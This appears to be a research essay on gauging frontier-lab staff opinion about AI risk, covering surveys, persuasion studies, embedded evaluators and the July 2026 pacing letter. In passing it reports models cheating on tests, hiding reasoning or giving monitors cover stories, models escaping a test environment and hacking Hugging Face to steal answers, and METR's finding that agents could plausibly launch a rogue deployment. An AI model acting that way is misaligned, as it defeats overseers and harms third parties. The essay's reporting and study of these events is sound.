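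The 2023 survey is less open to this problem because its organizers tried to avoid attracting people who were already worried. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress." About 15 percent took part. AI Impacts found that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The survey is therefore a reasonable estimate of what AI researchers thought in 2023, though not of what they think now.

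### Conversations and long debates

Unlike a printed text, a conversation can respond to a person's particular doubts. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, and discussed their reactions. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* reports that 24 of the 58 researchers with a recorded answer said they had changed their mind about something. Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 who answered a follow-up email said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work.

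The figure of 24 out of 58 is too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. The follow-up avoids most of this problem, since 95 percent of the people contacted replied. However, a "lasting effect" could be anything from a new career to remembering an interesting argument, and the researchers reported it to the person who had tried to persuade them.

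Gates could not predict which researchers would later report a lasting effect from their expectations about AGI or their initial sympathy for the arguments. Gates also found no large difference in sympathy between industry and academic researchers. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, industry researchers were more worried than academics, while in Field's survey they were slightly less worried. If working at a company reliably changed people's views on risk, these three comparisons should have agreed more closely, although none of them separated out frontier labs.

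The longest attempt at persuasion produced the least movement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. Most of the skeptics were "superforecasters," people with excellent records at predicting world events. They read, wrote and argued for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, report each group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

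- The skeptics went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.
- The worried group went from 25 to 20 percent.

Many participants did not attribute their change of view to the debate. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well, because each group could summarize the other's arguments. However, the organizers had picked people who disagreed strongly, and who are presumably harder to persuade than a typical job applicant.

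*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments that AI optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast, found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and in how they thought AI works, and less in their moral values. Information could in principle settle such a disagreement, but only if it bears on the point in dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants which events before 2030 would change their minds. The two groups of participants mostly named different events, and answering one of the best questions the researchers found would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

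The skeptics were generally unmoved by theory but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. One of the questions that mattered most was whether METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Lab staff often see such evidence first. The effect of eight weeks of argument may therefore understate how much a few months inside a lab could change a skeptic's mind.

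Participants also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That is sensible when peers are well informed, but it means an opinion can spread through a workplace faster than the evidence for it.

### What insiders learn first

Employees of a frontier lab can use models before release, read the results of failed tests, and see how much of the company's own research AI already does. They also know which safety concerns reached management and what happened next. Early access gives them little advantage once a model is released and anyone can try it, but an argument in a meeting may never become public.

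Some staff say the pace of AI progress has surprised them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy made by the GitHub user akrolsmir, preserves 70 public comments from signatories of the July 2026 petition on pacing AI. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that recent progress had been "a shock" even after he had spent three years evaluating what AI can do. Stephanie Chan, also of Google, has worked in AI for a decade and described being surprised every few months. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that things were moving "a lot faster than I had thought even a year ago" and that the pace was frightening.

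These people say evidence changed their minds, but much of that evidence was probably public. Anyone who compared the models on sale in 2025 and 2026 could have been surprised too. Signatories who had expected fast progress all along had less reason to write about it, so the comments don't show how common surprise was among staff.

Repeated surprise is also mixed evidence of expertise. A forecaster who keeps underestimating progress should make larger corrections until overestimates are about as common as underestimates. Chan wrote that the surprises kept coming "no matter how often I update my predictions." This suggests that working at a lab gives people a good understanding of what current models can do but a weaker sense of what comes next.

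Two comments from Anthropic staff describe work that outsiders can't easily observe. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the company's base models, wrote that the models do more of that work every month and have significantly sped up progress. Alex Cloud wrote that a year earlier Claude mostly suggested additions to Cloud's code, and now it runs whole experiments from high-level instructions. Outsiders can also give Claude instructions, but they can't see how much faster Anthropic's next model is arriving because of Claude's work.

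Colleagues can see similar things and still judge them differently. Jeremy Hadfield, another member of Anthropic's technical staff, signed the same petition but did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Hadfield and Kaufmann may have had different access or temperaments, but both are closer to the evidence than almost anyone outside, and they have still reached different conclusions about the current pace.

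Some inside information is itself staff opinion. In early 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development, because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had reached the top of most of the tests meant to measure this, so, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Those 16 had watched the model work and may well have been right. But if a colleague accepted the conclusion because of the survey, that colleague's agreement would add little further evidence for it.

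### When the information becomes public

Researchers can test the persuasion explanation without a lab's cooperation by checking whether outsiders move toward the staff's view after a release gives them access to the same model.

A test of whether inside information changes minds should compare outsiders' views after a model's release with staff views from before it, when only the staff had the model. Suppose that in January, 70 percent of a lab's staff and 40 percent of outside researchers expect AI to do most AI research within three years. The lab releases its new model in June, and the outsiders' figure rises to 60 percent. The outsiders now have roughly the information the staff had in January, and they have closed 20 of the 30 points that separated them from the staff then. But by June the staff have been using the next model, and their own figure has reached 85 percent. Comparing the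 two groups in June would show the gap shrinking only from 30 points to 25, which would make the release seem to have convinced hardly anyone.

Outsiders might have moved some of those 20 points anyway, because of other companies' models or the news. A researcher could estimate that part by following outsiders who never tried the new model, provided that the people who did try it weren't already more open to changing their minds. The remaining 10-point gap between the outsiders and the staff's January view could come from selection, motivated belief, or experience that people can't get from using a released model.

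No one seems to have run this test with proper surveys, but there are individual cases. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described changing his forecast. He wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He attributed the change to three months of debating the question and watching AI improve at tasks with checkable answers.

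This fits the persuasion account. In July, an anonymous Anthropic employee complained in a comment on the petition that outsiders still took talk of AI's abilities for marketing, while people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four." Patel, who doesn't work at a lab, reached a similar timescale within four months. The forecasts differ, since an AI could match the best researchers and remain under control, but the gap gives a rough idea of how long insiders may stay ahead on a question like this.

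Patel is only one person, and he is included here because he changed his mind. As a podcaster who specializes in AI, he also hears far more from lab staff than most outsiders do, so he may have picked up their opinions along with the evidence. He changed his mind about how fast AI will improve, which doesn't show whether outsiders who see what lab staff see would also want the labs to keep building.

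Others have looked at much the same public evidence and changed their views less. A reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel (2026) that "this is not what I am seeing at all." In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel answered that he had argued for a year and a half that the models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. People evidently get different evidence from the same released model, depending on whether they watch it prove theorems or use it for office work.

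Two better-known outsiders also still disagree. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, puts it above 50 percent. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that society needs a plan in either case. Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI could explain his higher estimate, but anything he learned there is now two years old and may be outdated, and he may have joined the company already expecting advanced AI soon.

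### Evaluators with access

An embedded evaluator, someone employed by an outside body and given access to a lab's internal information, can see more than the finished product released to the public. Evaluators would be a better test of persuasion than new employees, because the lab didn't hire them for sharing its mission and doesn't pay them in stock. If they come to agree with the staff after seeing the same information, self-selection by employees becomes a weaker explanation.

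Anthropic and OpenAI set up arrangements like this in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

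OpenAI's agreements were only weeks old at the start of December, so most of the evidence so far comes from METR's work. Before it embedded anyone at Anthropic, METR had already studied four companies from the inside. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier reviews. METR tested internal models and could read their chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

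METR's finding supports the staff who say that the technology is dangerous, and it comes from people with no stake in a lab's valuation. It is also close to what the skeptics in the 2023 debates said would change their minds, though perhaps not close enough, because "plausibly" starting a minimal rogue deployment is a weaker result than showing that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Asking those 11 skeptics for a new estimate would be an easy and useful version of the release test.

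On November 5, 2026, after three months inside Anthropic, METR released its second relevant publication, which assessed how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Eight days later, Patel cited it as his first piece of evidence that AI is already dramatically accelerating progress at the frontier. As an outsider, he got this inside information through an evaluator and found it convincing. But it can't have caused most of his change of mind, which by his own account had been under way for three months.

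Neither publication settles whether the access changed the evaluators' minds. Nobody appears to have published what METR's staff believed before they went in. People who take a job testing AI for catastrophic risks are presumably more worried than the average engineer, so they may have expected to find something alarming. Using outside evaluators replaces selection by the company with selection by the evaluator's employer, which is an improvement only when the two select for different things. METR and Anthropic probably select for similar views on how dangerous AI is, but they may differ more on whether Anthropic should keep building it. An evaluator's change of mind would be most informative on that second question.

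Comparing the six people who have access with colleagues who don't would partly address this problem, since METR hired all of them. If both groups recorded their forecasts before the access began and again six months later, any extra change in the six people's forecasts would probably come from what they saw or the people they saw it with. But six is a tiny sample, and METR may have sent those who most wanted to go.

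Another problem is that labs influence what evaluators publish. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR gave each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public one, but they had no control over METR's wording or conclusions. If a company keeps the most alarming or most reassuring evidence out of the public report, readers will find the evaluators' conclusion less convincing than the evaluators do, and the release test will wrongly suggest that the information doesn't persuade people.

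Labs also choose whom to let in. A company that expected bad news could pick a lenient reviewer, and a reviewer who wants to be invited back may soften a close judgment. Bank examiners don't depend on the bank's goodwill for access. After several months of sharing an office, evaluators may come to like the staff they are assessing and then drift toward their views, for the same social reasons that new employees do.

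### Information or motivated belief

The clearest sign of motivated belief is a change of view that happens before the person has learned anything. Bailey, for example, stopped finding the lab job appealing after promising to donate the extra pay, before seeing any inside information.

In replies to readers, Bailey added that the company was Google DeepMind and that the likely alternative was a job at Australia's new AI safety institute. One reader suggested that the thought of giving away a large sum may have been unpleasant, so the promise created a new aversion to the job rather than exposing an old attraction. Someone could test this by promising to give away the extra pay from an equally lucrative job unrelated to AI and seeing whether that job also loses its appeal.

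Bailey's list of ways that joining a lab could backfire includes coming to believe, falsely, that alignment "isn't that hard actually." In Bailey's view, the harder someone thinks alignment is, the less they should value working at a frontier company, so an employee who wants to feel good about the job has a reason to think alignment is easy. Researchers could therefore track staff's beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive separately from their beliefs about how hard alignment is. Evidence of fast progress should make staff expect powerful AI sooner. If the same staff also come to think alignment is easier, and evaluators with the same access don't, motivated belief would be a likely cause.

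*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, by a researcher who studied these biases before turning to alignment, notes that their measured effects on specific tasks are modest but can compound in complicated problems. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe requires five things to happen and gives each an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The total risk is 33 percent. If wishful thinking lowers each figure to 72 percent, a change that would not look unreasonable to a colleague, the total falls to 19 percent.

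People can also have motives to believe that AI is dangerous. A commenter on the study by Rosenberg and colleagues argued that the worried participants had more to lose by changing their minds than the superforecasters did, because if the worried are right, they are among the most important people in history. The commenter therefore discounted their confidence. Lab employees can have motives in both directions, since believing that AI is extremely dangerous makes their work seem important, and believing that their own company can handle it makes the work easier to defend.

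An evaluator could test whether staff follow the evidence, without having to guess at their motives. Before a new model finishes training, staff could write down which test results would make them want to stop, and how much each result should change their estimate of the risk. After the tests, the evaluator could compare their reactions with what they wrote. Staff who respond as they said they would are probably following the evidence. If alarming results repeatedly change their estimates less than they said they should, while reassuring results change them by the full amount, something other than the information is shaping what they believe.

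## Confidential surveys and interviews with lab staff

Asking staff to write down their predictions works only if they write what they think. An employee who wants the company to stop training new models, but expects trouble for saying so, might give an evaluator the same reassuring answer they would give a reporter. The most direct way to measure this chilling effect is to compare employees' answers when their employer can identify them with their answers when nobody can. The difference between the two sets of answers is the concealment term, P − B, in the earlier equation.

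A researcher could randomly assign staff to answer either under their own names or anonymously. Asking each person both ways would not work well, because many would remember their first answer and stick to it. Suppose 600 employees answer whether their company should keep building frontier AI, 300 under their own names and 300 anonymously. If 85 percent of the named group and 65 percent of the anonymous group say yes, the estimated gap is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Fear may not explain the whole gap, since some people exaggerate or joke when they answer anonymously.

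Confidential survey and interview data are hard to get because the employer holds the staff list and employees have to believe a promise of anonymity. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a 2025 questionnaire about productivity, began by asking for the respondent's name, then asked for their team, their years of experience, how many people they managed, whether they did research or engineering, and when they joined. Even without the name, colleagues could probably recognize someone from the other answers. But researchers need some of these details to compare newcomers with veterans, or safety researchers with accountants. An outside body could collect them and publish results only for large groups.

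Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that American law generally protects private-sector workers only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing, which excludes most warnings about AI safety. An employee who describes a confidential test result to explain a worry may therefore have no legal protection. Researchers can avoid most of this risk by asking only for opinions, but they will learn less from the answers.

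### Questions that hide individual answers

Two methods can help when staff don't trust the researcher either. In a list experiment, respondents report only how many statements they accept, never which ones. Suppose a researcher randomly splits 400 employees into two groups of 200. The first group sees four harmless statements:

- I have worked at a university.
- I cycle to work at least once a week.
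- I have lived in more than two countries.
- I prefer mornings to evenings.

The second group sees the same four statements plus a fifth, "My company should stop training more powerful models." If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second agrees with 2.2, the extra 0.3 must come from the fifth statement, so about 30 percent of staff agree with it. If only 12 percent say the same thing under their own names, the estimated gap is 18 points.

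An answer of "two" doesn't reveal whether an employee accepts the fifth statement, but an answer of "five" does, so the researcher should choose four other harmless statements that hardly anyone accepts together.

This method is imprecise. If people's totals typically differ from the average by about one statement, the 30 percent estimate could be off by 20 points in either direction, and the gap could be anything from zero to 38 points. Reducing the error to 5 points would take more than 6,000 respondents, about twice OpenAI's headcount in mid-2025.

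The economist Stanley Warner proposed the other method, randomized response, in 1965. In one common version, each employee privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. Those who roll a 1 must say yes, those who roll a 6 must say no, and everyone else answers honestly. Suppose 300 employees take part and 110 say yes. About 50 people should have rolled a 1 and another 50 a 6. That leaves 60 yeses among about 200 honest answers, or 30 percent, with an error of about 8 points either way.

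Nobody can tell whether a particular yes was sincere. But some nervous employees will say no even when their die roll requires a yes. If a fifth of the staff always said no, the researcher would count 88 yeses instead of 110, and the estimate would fall from 30 to 19 percent.

No one appears to have published results from either method with staff at a frontier lab. Randomized response seems the better choice for a single company, if employees understand the instructions and follow them.

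### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, is a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger protections for AI employees. With Coventry University, it has been running an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core questionnaire takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. It covers four subjects:

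- what concerns staff know of that someone could raise
- what stops people from speaking up
- how companies evaluate concerns
- which channels exist for reporting them

The university's ethics board approved the questions. Every question is optional, including the one about which company the respondent works for.

Anyone could pretend to work at a lab, so AIWI uses several checks. Its recruitment methods are meant to give a first indication of who respondents are. The survey includes questions about trivia that only insiders should know, and AIWI looks for contradictory answers and odd patterns in how people move through the form. These checks would probably stop a casual prankster but would be less effective against a former employee, who may know the same trivia.

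Verifying responses also conflicts with keeping them anonymous. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but its list of checks includes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. This may mean only harmless data such as the time spent on each page, but a frightened employee could reasonably want a clearer explanation. A trusted outsider could reduce the conflict by giving every employee a single-use code without recording who received which. Each response would then come from a real insider, and nobody could respond twice. The outsider would need the lab's help, or at least its staff list.

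AIWI tells participants that it will not compare or rank companies, which gives them less reason to protect their own. But AIWI has an interest in the outcome, since evidence of fear among staff would help its campaign. Coventry's involvement partly addresses that concern, and publishing the full questionnaire and anonymized totals would address more of it.

AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. The results should be good evidence about what respondents think holds people back. AIWI's list of subjects does not include whether a respondent's company should keep building frontier AI, so the survey may not measure how far private opinion on that question differs from what staff say in public.

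### Where the 82 percent figure comes from

In October 2026, the news site Tech.co reported that 82 percent of AI workers stay quiet about safety. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) attributes the figure to a survey that a firm called Movchan Agency published on its own blog. Of the respondents, 54 percent said they had stayed silent more than once. When asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent mentioned fear of losing equity.

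This figure is weak evidence. Mousicos doesn't give the number of respondents, define "AI worker" or say who paid for the survey, and it is unclear whether anyone from a frontier lab took part. The answers about equity don't settle that, because many technology companies pay staff partly in shares. Another 72 percent said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capability. That could mean that worry is widespread among AI workers, or that worried people were more likely to take the survey.

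The headline is also narrower than the question, which covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy." The 82 percent would therefore include an engineer who kept quiet about an overoptimistic sales demonstration.

Respondents were asked whether they had ever stayed silent, so even a perfect sample would not show how often they do. An engineer who speaks up nine times out of ten has an 83 percent chance of having kept quiet at least once after 17 separate concerns. A workforce of such engineers would produce almost exactly the reported figure, even though most concerns would be raised in a meeting. Asking whether people raised their most recent concern would give a much better idea of how often staff stay silent.

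### What anonymous sources can establish

Interviews can pick up objections that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire. Sources told Mills of Axios, for a report of November 24, 2026, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The main reasons they gave were that rewarding a model for passing tests during training also makes it better at cheating on them, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or produce a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

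More than two dozen people spoke to Mills, which is enough to show that such doubts exist, but not how common they are. Suppose the two companies have 5,000 employees between them. A reporter would find 25 sources if 5 percent of staff (250 people) had serious doubts and one in ten of those would talk, but also if half of staff (2,500 people) had them and one in a hundred would talk.

Some of the sources also worked outside the two companies, and the word "many" is based on what they believed about other people's opinions. Members of a group misjudge each other's opinions when there is pluralistic ignorance.

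These people hid some views more than others. Senior staff express alarm about the technology openly. In September, Hubinger wrote under his own name that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe." The anonymous sources went further mainly in criticizing their leaders. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profits first. Employees have more to lose from criticizing their bosses than from saying that AI is dangerous, so the chilling effect should be strongest on such criticism.

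The sources also described debates inside the companies, so at least some colleagues had already heard the objections. Staff may argue freely at work but keep quiet in public. Secrecy would explain some of that silence even if nobody feared punishment for their opinions, because it is hard to show why an unreleased model is unsafe without revealing what it did.

In response to the worries, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

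Staff at AI labs were already privately worried in 2024. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a report commissioned by the US government whose co-author said the level of concern among staff was "difficult to overstate." We could tell whether concern has grown since then only if someone had asked comparable groups of staff the same question in 2024 and again later.

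Interviews are more useful for learning why people keep quiet. IMF staff described the risk to their careers to the fund's evaluators, but fear is only one possible reason. In *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), University of Manchester researchers interviewed engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organizations. The engineers readily named ethical problems with the systems they built, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. The published summary does not mention frontier labs, but the same could happen there. An engineer who thinks objecting is useless may be as quiet as one who expects punishment, but whistleblower protections would do much less to help the engineer who thinks it is useless.

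### Polls run by the employer

Anthropic has polled its staff for several of its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. These polls are small and cover what a model can do. For the April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50 percent chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it. The company concluded that the model was not close to replacing its research staff.

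A few employees gave their employer more alarming answers than its official conclusion. This is modest evidence that staff feel free to disagree about a technical question, but it doesn't show that they would feel equally free to say the company should stop.

Anthropic wrote that it suspected the poll numbers would fall after "a clarifying dialogue," as they had for the previous release, although it held no such dialogue this time. The company may be right that people misunderstood the question. But these dialogues are troubling because an employee who changes an answer after talking with people who wanted a different one may have been corrected or may have given in, and the final figure would be the same in both cases.

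Clarifying a survey question can also mislead, even without any pressure, if only the people who gave one answer hear the clarification. Suppose 4 of 20 employees say a model can replace a researcher and 16 say it can't, and a quarter of each group misread the question. Correcting only those who said yes reduces the number of yes answers from 4 to 3. Correcting everyone raises it to 7, because 4 of the people who said no also change their answers. An outside interviewer who spoke to all 20 would avoid both the pressure and the one-sided correction.

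Individual answers matter a lot in samples this small. When METR reviewed the earlier survey of 16 staff about Opus 4.6, it noted that one respondent (6 percent of the sample) had never directly given the model less than a 50 percent chance of matching an entry-level researcher within three months.

Anthropic may have moved away from these polls. The contents list of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes no staff survey. The company wrote that the main reason for its judgment was its experience of using the model in daily work. Staff opinion presumably still affects such a judgment. For Mythos Preview, the official in charge of the company's safety policy based the equivalent judgment partly on conversations with employees. But without a poll, outsiders can't see how many employees disagreed.

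Anthropic ran its larger survey on productivity in August 2025. It acknowledged that the answers were not anonymous, that staff may have exaggerated how much Claude helped them, and that future research would benefit from anonymous data. Some staff were blunt anyway, including one who said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job." But it is safer to tell an employer that you are worried about your career than that its main project is a mistake.

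In a poll run by their employer, staff who disagree under their own names probably mean it, while some of those who agree may just be cautious. Such a poll can therefore give a minimum estimate of dissent. If 15 percent of staff told management that the company should stop building, the share who privately think so would probably be at least that high.

### Whether anonymous surveys attract the aggrieved

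Anonymous surveys may have the opposite fault, because people with a grievance have more reason to answer. If 60 percent of respondents said they had hidden a safety concern, a lab could fairly object that mostly unhappy staff had responded.

If the response rate is known, readers can calculate how much this could matter. Suppose 400 of a lab's 1,000 employees answer, and 240 of them say they have hidden a concern. The true figure is 24 percent if none of the other 600 has hidden one, and 84 percent if all of them have. In general, if a share r of the staff responds and a share y of respondents say yes, the true share lies between r × y and r × y + (1 − r). The table shows the range when 60 percent of respondents say yes.

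| Response rate | Lowest possible share of all staff | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 96% |
| 40% | 24% | 84% |
| 80% | 48% | 68% |

The lower figure already allows for the worst case about who responded, so the objection can't reduce it further. Learning that at least 24 percent of a lab's staff had hidden a safety concern would be important even if unhappy staff were more likely to respond. At a 10 percent response rate, the survey would establish very little.

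A researcher can narrow the range by assuming that people who have hidden a concern are between half and twice as likely to respond as everyone else. If 60 percent of respondents say they have hidden a concern, the true share then lies between 43 and 75 percent. It could be higher than 60 percent because people frightened enough to hide a concern from colleagues may also be too frightened to answer a survey about it.

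The bounds hold only if every answer is honest, comes from a real employee and is counted once. Calculating them also requires knowing how many people had the chance to respond. In the productivity survey, Anthropic messaged 207 people directly and received 64 answers, a response rate of 31 percent. Any yes-or-no result from that group would have a range 69 percentage points wide. Anthropic received another 68 answers through posts in internal chat channels, but nobody knows how many people saw those posts, so that group's response rate is unknown.

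An open survey like AIWI's has the same difficulty. If the six companies had 20,000 eligible employees in total, and 200 of the 300 who answered had hidden a concern, the share of all eligible employees who had done so could be anything from 1 percent to 99.5 percent. Two hundred hidden concerns might still deserve urgent attention, depending on what they were about.

Reminders would raise the response rate and show what reluctant respondents are like. Researchers running an anonymous survey can send them to everyone and record only the week each answer arrived. If 70 percent of first-week respondents had hidden a concern, but only 45 percent of those who answered after a third reminder had, the share among people who never answered is probably also lower than 70 percent. If the late figure were higher than the early one, the lab's objection would be much weaker.

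## Open letters signed by name and anonymously

An open letter shows how many employees signed, but not how many disagreed, never heard about it, or agreed and kept quiet. Unlike most surveys, though, it shows who was willing to be named. The largest letter so far from AI staff let people sign anonymously after proving where they worked, so it gives a rough idea of how cautious employees are at several labs.

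### What the signers asked for

The statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, 2026. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, includes the full text. The signers wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

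The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone who wants their company to build as fast as it can this year could sign without contradicting themselves. A signature is therefore fairly good evidence that an employee thinks AI could become dangerous, but weak evidence about whether they think their employer should keep building it.

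About a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reports that the incident alarmed people inside and outside the labs. It may have persuaded some employees to sign, but it could also have persuaded anyone else who read the news.

The list of signers that akrolsmir copied on the first day has 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The signers include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Coxon also signed, six weeks before resigning, as did the three employees OpenAI fired in October. The table shows the number of anonymous entries by employer.

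| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Other companies | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| All | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |

Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus on this point" across rival companies. The number of signers can't establish that without the number of people who could have signed. In an estimate reproduced by thezvi, Andrew Trask divided the first evening's signatures by each company's employee count on LinkedIn and got 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google.

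The Google figure is probably too high. Trask used a headcount of 10,219, which looks like Google DeepMind's alone, but the signers included people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employs nearly 200,000 people, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). About 0.1 percent of that total signed.

Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a repost on a Chinese technology site, gives a much higher estimate for Anthropic of roughly one employee in four, which would mean a staff of only about 2,100. It gives no source for that staff size, so Trask's figure is the better guide, although LinkedIn profiles can be out of date. Even on the higher estimate, about three quarters of Anthropic's employees had not signed the statement, although their chief executive had signed it.

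Few people at Anthropic could have thought it risky to agree publicly with Amodei and the company, so most of those who did not sign must have had reasons other than fear. Some presumably disagreed, and others were busy, didn't hear about the statement in time, or don't sign petitions. The same reasons must apply at Google and OpenAI, so it would be a mistake to count everyone there who didn't sign as either an opponent or a frightened supporter.

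### Why people hide their names

Anonymous signers have told the organizers something they don't want publicly linked to their own names. This is concealment as the earlier equation defines it, and it comes from real employees, since Huxiu reports that signers had to verify themselves with a work email address or proof of employment, such as a photo of their badge.

Google's signers signed anonymously about twice as often as OpenAI's, and chance would very rarely produce so large a gap between groups of this size. Meta's share is less certain because, with 62 signers, it could easily be off by 10 points in either direction. Google's staff also had less reason to think that their employer approved. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed an international regulator two weeks earlier, but by the day after publication OpenAI and Anthropic had commented and Google's official account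 had not. We would therefore expect chilling to produce a higher anonymous share at Google.

But people can hide their names from someone other than their employer. A signer may want to avoid abuse online, or hope to work one day for a company that dislikes the statement. A foreign employee may not want to be seen pressing the US government for anything while waiting for a visa. Such reasons seem common, since 128 people at Anthropic hid their names on a statement that their chief executive signed. Some may have signed before they knew he had, but fear of Anthropic is still a poor explanation for most of the hidden names.

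The other labs can therefore serve as a crude baseline. If Google's signers had withheld their names as often as signers at Anthropic or OpenAI, 34 to 46 of them would have been anonymous instead of 67. Something particular to Google might explain the extra 21 to 33. It could be fear of the company, or that Google is older and larger and its staff are less used to commenting on AI policy in public.

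The anonymous share can also be low because people are too afraid to sign at all. Suppose that 100 employees at each of three labs agree with a letter:

- At a relaxed lab, 54 sign by name and 6 anonymously.
- At a nervous lab, 20 sign by name and 20 anonymously.
- At a frightened lab, 9 sign by name and 1 anonymously, because hardly anyone trusts the organizers to keep a secret.

The anonymous share is 10 percent at both the most relaxed lab and the most frightened one. The signatures differ only in number, and an outsider would not know that 100 people at each lab agreed with the letter. The real signers had some reason for distrust, since a verification message sent to a work account leaves a record on a system their employer controls.

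The February 2026 letter urging Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands is a better comparison, because many of the same people could have signed both it and the July letter. When the February letter had more than 450 signers, Engadget found that about half were anonymous, compared with 24 percent for the July letter.

Part of the difference comes from who signed. About four fifths of the first 200 signers in February worked at Google, where people also hid their names more often in July. If those 200 had hidden their names at the same rates as their companies' July signers, about 32 percent would have been anonymous. The remaining gap of about 18 points probably has to do with the letter itself. In February, signers told their own employers to turn down the US military, while in July they asked the government for something that two of the employers supported. This fits chilling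 well, but it doesn't show whether people were more afraid of their managers or of the Pentagon.

### Whether signers were following their employers

Signing a petition seems to take less courage when the chief executive has signed it too. Anthropic said in its official response, quoted by thezvi, "We support this petition," and mentioned that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. OpenAI was more cautious, saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to help develop the tools, but it didn't mention the petition in the quoted text. News reports, including *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), described both responses as endorsements. According to Axios, Altman spoke the next day of a "need" to slow AI development.

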